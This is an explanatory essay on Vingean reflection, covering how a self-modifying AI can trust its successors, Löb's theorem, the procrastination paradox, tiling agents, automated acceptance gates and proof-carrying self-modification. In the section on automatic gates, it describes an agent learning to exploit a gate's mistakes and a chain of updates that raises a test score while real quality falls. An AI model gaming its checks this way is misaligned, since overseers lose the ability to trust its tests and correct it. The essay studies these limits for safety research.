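Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named this problem "Vingean reflection" in a 2015 technical report. MIRI's *New report* defines it as an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, points out that smaller decisions can have the same structure. A chess program that could reason about itself would spend another minute thinking only if it expected its further thoughts to aim at winning, even though it couldn't know those thoughts in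 advance.

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* compares a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. Verifying a general running an entire war would be much harder, because it would have more freedom and would come up with strategies that nobody expected. Standard decision theory is little help here because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, it assumes that agents are logically omniscient, and such an agent would work out what its successor was going to do.

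### One proof for every action

A parent can approve actions it has never considered by using a *quantifier*, a phrase such as "for every" that makes one statement cover many cases. If G is the goal, the parent tries to establish that, for every action *b*, the successor takes *b* only if it has a proof that *b* achieves G. Arbital's general rule is that what the successor senses, thinks and does should appear only inside quantifiers.

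Suppose the successor will control the valve that fills a water tank, and G is that the tank doesn't overflow. The successor reads ten sensors with 100 possible readings each, so it could receive 10²⁰ different inputs. A clever but untrusted part of it suggests a valve setting, along with a proof that this setting achieves G. A simple checker then goes through the proof line by line. If the proof is valid, the successor uses the setting, and otherwise it closes the valve. The parent can reason as follows:

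1. According to the successor's code, every setting it uses either has a valid proof or is the closed valve.
2. Closing the valve achieves G.
3. Any setting with a valid proof that it achieves G does achieve G.
4. So every setting the successor uses achieves G.

This argument would be just as short for 10²⁰ inputs as for ten. The parent also doesn't need to know how the untrusted part finds its settings, so that part can be much smarter than the parent.

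Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call this design a *suggester-verifier* in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. In their version, the successor must prove that an action has at least as much expected utility as a default action. The default might be to do nothing, which is at least unlikely to destroy the world.

### Löb's theorem

The difficult step is showing that any setting with a valid proof achieves G. Someone who trusts the successor's proof system will accept this at once, but the parent has to prove it. If the parent and successor use the same proof system, T, then T has to prove statements of the form "if T proves P, then P."

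Suppose T could prove this for every statement P, including 0 = 1. Since T also proves that 0 is not 1, it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which means that it is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system can prove its own consistency if it can express ordinary arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs. So T would be inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that an overflowing tank is not overflowing.

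*Löb's theorem* extends this to individual statements. If T proves "if T proves P, then P," then T already proves P. The theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P." Make a larger system by adding to T the assumption that P is false.
2. The larger system can prove that T does not prove P, since otherwise P would be true.
3. Adding "P is false" to T produces a contradiction only if T proves P. The larger system has therefore proved that it is itself consistent.
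4. By Gödel's theorem, the larger system must be inconsistent. So T proves P.

T must therefore already prove a statement before it can prove that its own proofs of that statement are sound. For the parent to trust all of the successor's proofs about valve settings in advance, T would already have to prove that every setting is safe in every situation, including a fully open valve on a full tank. In Fallenstein and Soares' version, the parent would have to prove that its successor's default is the worst of all possible policies.

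Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. The successor may still be safe. If everything T proves is true, the tank will never overflow, and people looking at the design from outside can see why. But the parent can't prove this, so it may have to reject even an exact copy of itself. The parent could check each of the successor's proofs as it arrived, without trusting T in general, but then it would be approving actions one at a time.

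### Putting off the button

Fallenstein and Soares also show what can go wrong if an agent is allowed to trust its own proof system. In their example, an agent's only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it can wait. The agent repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

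This problem is called the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids it because the Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from proving that waiting is safe, so it takes its default action and presses the button. Any remedy for the obstacle therefore must not bring the paradox back. *Embedded Agency* describes the same dilemma. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust them for no reason tend to be consistent but may put things off forever.

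### Weaker and stronger successors

The simplest remedy is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. But after seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone the problem.

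Fallenstein had found a better partial solution, an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each can trust the next, so an agent can justify any number of rewrites. However, this trust covers only claims that a computer-checkable condition holds at every step, such as "at every step, the AI has not destroyed the world." It doesn't cover "the button gets pressed eventually," because no finite number of steps without a press could refute that.

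Long-term rewards fit this form if later rewards count for less. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and counts for 90% as much as the previous step's reward. The rewards after the first 100 steps then add less than 0.0003 to the total. Fallenstein and Soares use this kind of limit to turn a comparison between two infinite futures into a series of finite comparisons that a computer can check.

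Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built part of this theory into HOL4, a program that helps people write and check proofs. Their method lets a user infer a formula from the fact that it is provable. It requires assuming that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), building it exposed difficulties that were not obvious from the theory.

### Trust without proofs

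Practical agents will mostly reason with probabilities rather than proofs, and Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning in the same way. Using probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem, since an early probabilistic system had almost the same procrastination paradox.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to change itself. They say that properties *tile* if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

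In their simplest result, an agent chooses its whole policy at once, deciding how to respond to every possible observation. It never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its results depend only on what it does and not on which code it runs, because any modification would make it follow a policy it could have chosen anyway. But this agent plans all its later actions itself, so it never has to trust a successor whose actions it can't foresee.

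An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. In one of Demski and colleagues' examples, the agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses red on the other occasion, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it chooses red, even though it would do better by rewriting itself to choose green both times. Demski and colleagues can prove that this kind of agent won't want to modify itself if they assume that such traps don't occur, but they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for more realistic ones. One of these concerns how well the agent predicts its own later choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith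 in Joint Argmax* finds that errors in these predictions add to the final error without being magnified, though they would still have to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

Nobody seems to have removed the obstacle since. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent uses them to reason about itself, and proposes two that don't. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the obstacle in place and requires only that an agent approximately trust its successor for a limited period. *Math for AI safety* lists a related question as open: if T has a proof of "if T proves P, then P" that is *k* symbols long, how long might the shortest proof of P be? The answer matters for real agents, which have limited time to search for proofs.

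A comment on Demski's post about this research, *seeking collaborators*, suggests assuming instead that some top level of the system never changes. The rest might still become very powerful, and its good behaviour might be easier to prove.

### Automatic gates

Some systems already have a fixed level of this kind. An agent proposes a change to its code or prompts, and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests, accepts or rejects it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that any gate that always reaches a decision will reject some genuine improvements or accept some changes that are not improvements.

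Suppose a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad otherwise, and the current program outputs 0. Someone proposes a replacement that runs the gate on itself. The replacement outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong whatever it decides. Moser and colleagues also rule out randomized gates that are wrong at most a third of the time.

The theorem doesn't rule out a safe gate, since a gate that rejects every change never accepts a bad one. A gate that requires a proof of improvement can also be safe, but it will reject some real improvements. Most proposals won't contain a copy of the gate, but an agent that can predict the gate's decisions may learn to exploit its mistakes.

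Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be exactly right about a limited score, such as performance on a fixed set of tests with a time limit, while the program's real quality falls. Suppose each update lets the program pass one more test but breaks two abilities the tests don't cover. After ten updates, the program passes ten more tests and has lost twenty abilities. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the test score rises and the true score falls at every step.

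Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, considered a gate for actions instead of updates. This "governor" would block any action that broke a given set of rules, so engineers wouldn't have to verify the agent again whenever its code changed. Successors complicate this, because the rules must also forbid building an agent that would break them, and no general procedure can decide whether a given program would do so. Engineers could require the agent to give every successor the same governor, but all of them would then need the same kinds of inputs and outputs.

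### Proving what a robot will try to do

Engineers can already prove useful properties of agents with simpler designs. A *belief-desire-intention* agent stores what it believes, what it wants and what it has decided to do as explicit items, and updates them by written rules. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes Gwendolen, a language that Louise Dennis and colleagues developed for programming such agents. Gwendolen works with *model checkers*, which explore the states a program can reach to see whether a given property always holds.

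*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues, 2013) proves that if a robot built to lift rubble off trapped people believes a person is at a certain position, it will eventually form an intention to free them. The proof covers every position without listing the robot's movements, much as the parent's argument covers every valve setting. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle here because the robot follows rules instead of acting on what it can prove.

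It could not be proved that the robot will eventually believe the person is free, because it keeps lifting rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear, which may never happen. The proof also starts from what the robot believes, so if a faulty sensor shows nobody under the rubble, the robot can leave someone there without violating the proved property.

This is strong design evidence about the robot's aim, because it links the robot's beliefs to its intentions in every case the model covers. It is much weaker evidence about whether the robot will succeed. The control architecture paper goes further by having the agent compare the likely consequences of its choices with a model checker that runs while it works, but the accuracy of those forecasts still depends on the model.

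### Modifications that carry proofs

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that programs could safely rewrite themselves if every change had to come with a proof. Programs that can change the rules of their own language while running have existed for decades, but their behavior was very hard to predict. Amin thinks this is becoming manageable because proof checkers are now practical and language models can write both the changes and the proofs. Nobody has to trust the language model, because a small, separate checker examines each proof.

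Her main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. In its notation, (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2. A proposed change lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. An accompanying proof, checked in the Lean proof system, shows that the change is a *conservative extension*, meaning roughly that it adds new behaviour without altering what already worked. The expression (+ 1 2) still gives 3, so the interpreter accepts the change. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6 and no valid proof exists.

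If each change preserves everything that worked before it, any number of changes will preserve everything the original interpreter did. The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only by passing a gate one level up. The system avoids the Löbian obstacle because it doesn't have to prove that its proof checker is trustworthy. People trust the checker instead, as the comment on Demski's post proposed for the top level.

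An interpreter is a favourable case because the results that must stay the same are easy to specify exactly. Specifying what a new version of a language model must preserve would be much harder, since its developers want many of its answers to change. Amin leaves open which combinations of systems and gates can work.

### Valid proofs and unwanted results

A proof can be valid even if its formal goal isn't what people wanted. The tank's controller could prevent overflow by keeping the valve closed forever, but the town would then have no water. Amin's interpreter could accept the multiplication rule even though the rule made mistakes harder to notice. If a programmer left out a plus sign and typed (2 3 4), the program would continue with 24 instead of reporting an error.

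The proof may also rely on a false description of the world. If the valve sticks open or rain gets into the tank, the tank may overflow even though the checker accepted only valid proofs. Fallenstein and Soares put everything the agent knows about its environment into the definition of expected utility, which the agent's proofs assume. They allow some probability that the agent stops working as described, but somebody still has to estimate that probability and how bad the result would be.

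Jilk concludes that attempts to guarantee good outcomes in the physical world are futile, and that people should stop using words like "guarantee" and "ensure" about the safety of general AI. He is right that a proof about an agent's intentions can't guarantee what happens, but it can rule out some causes of failure. If the tank overflows and the proofs were valid, the engineers can look for the fault in the valve, the sensors or their description of the tank, rather than in how the program chose its settings.
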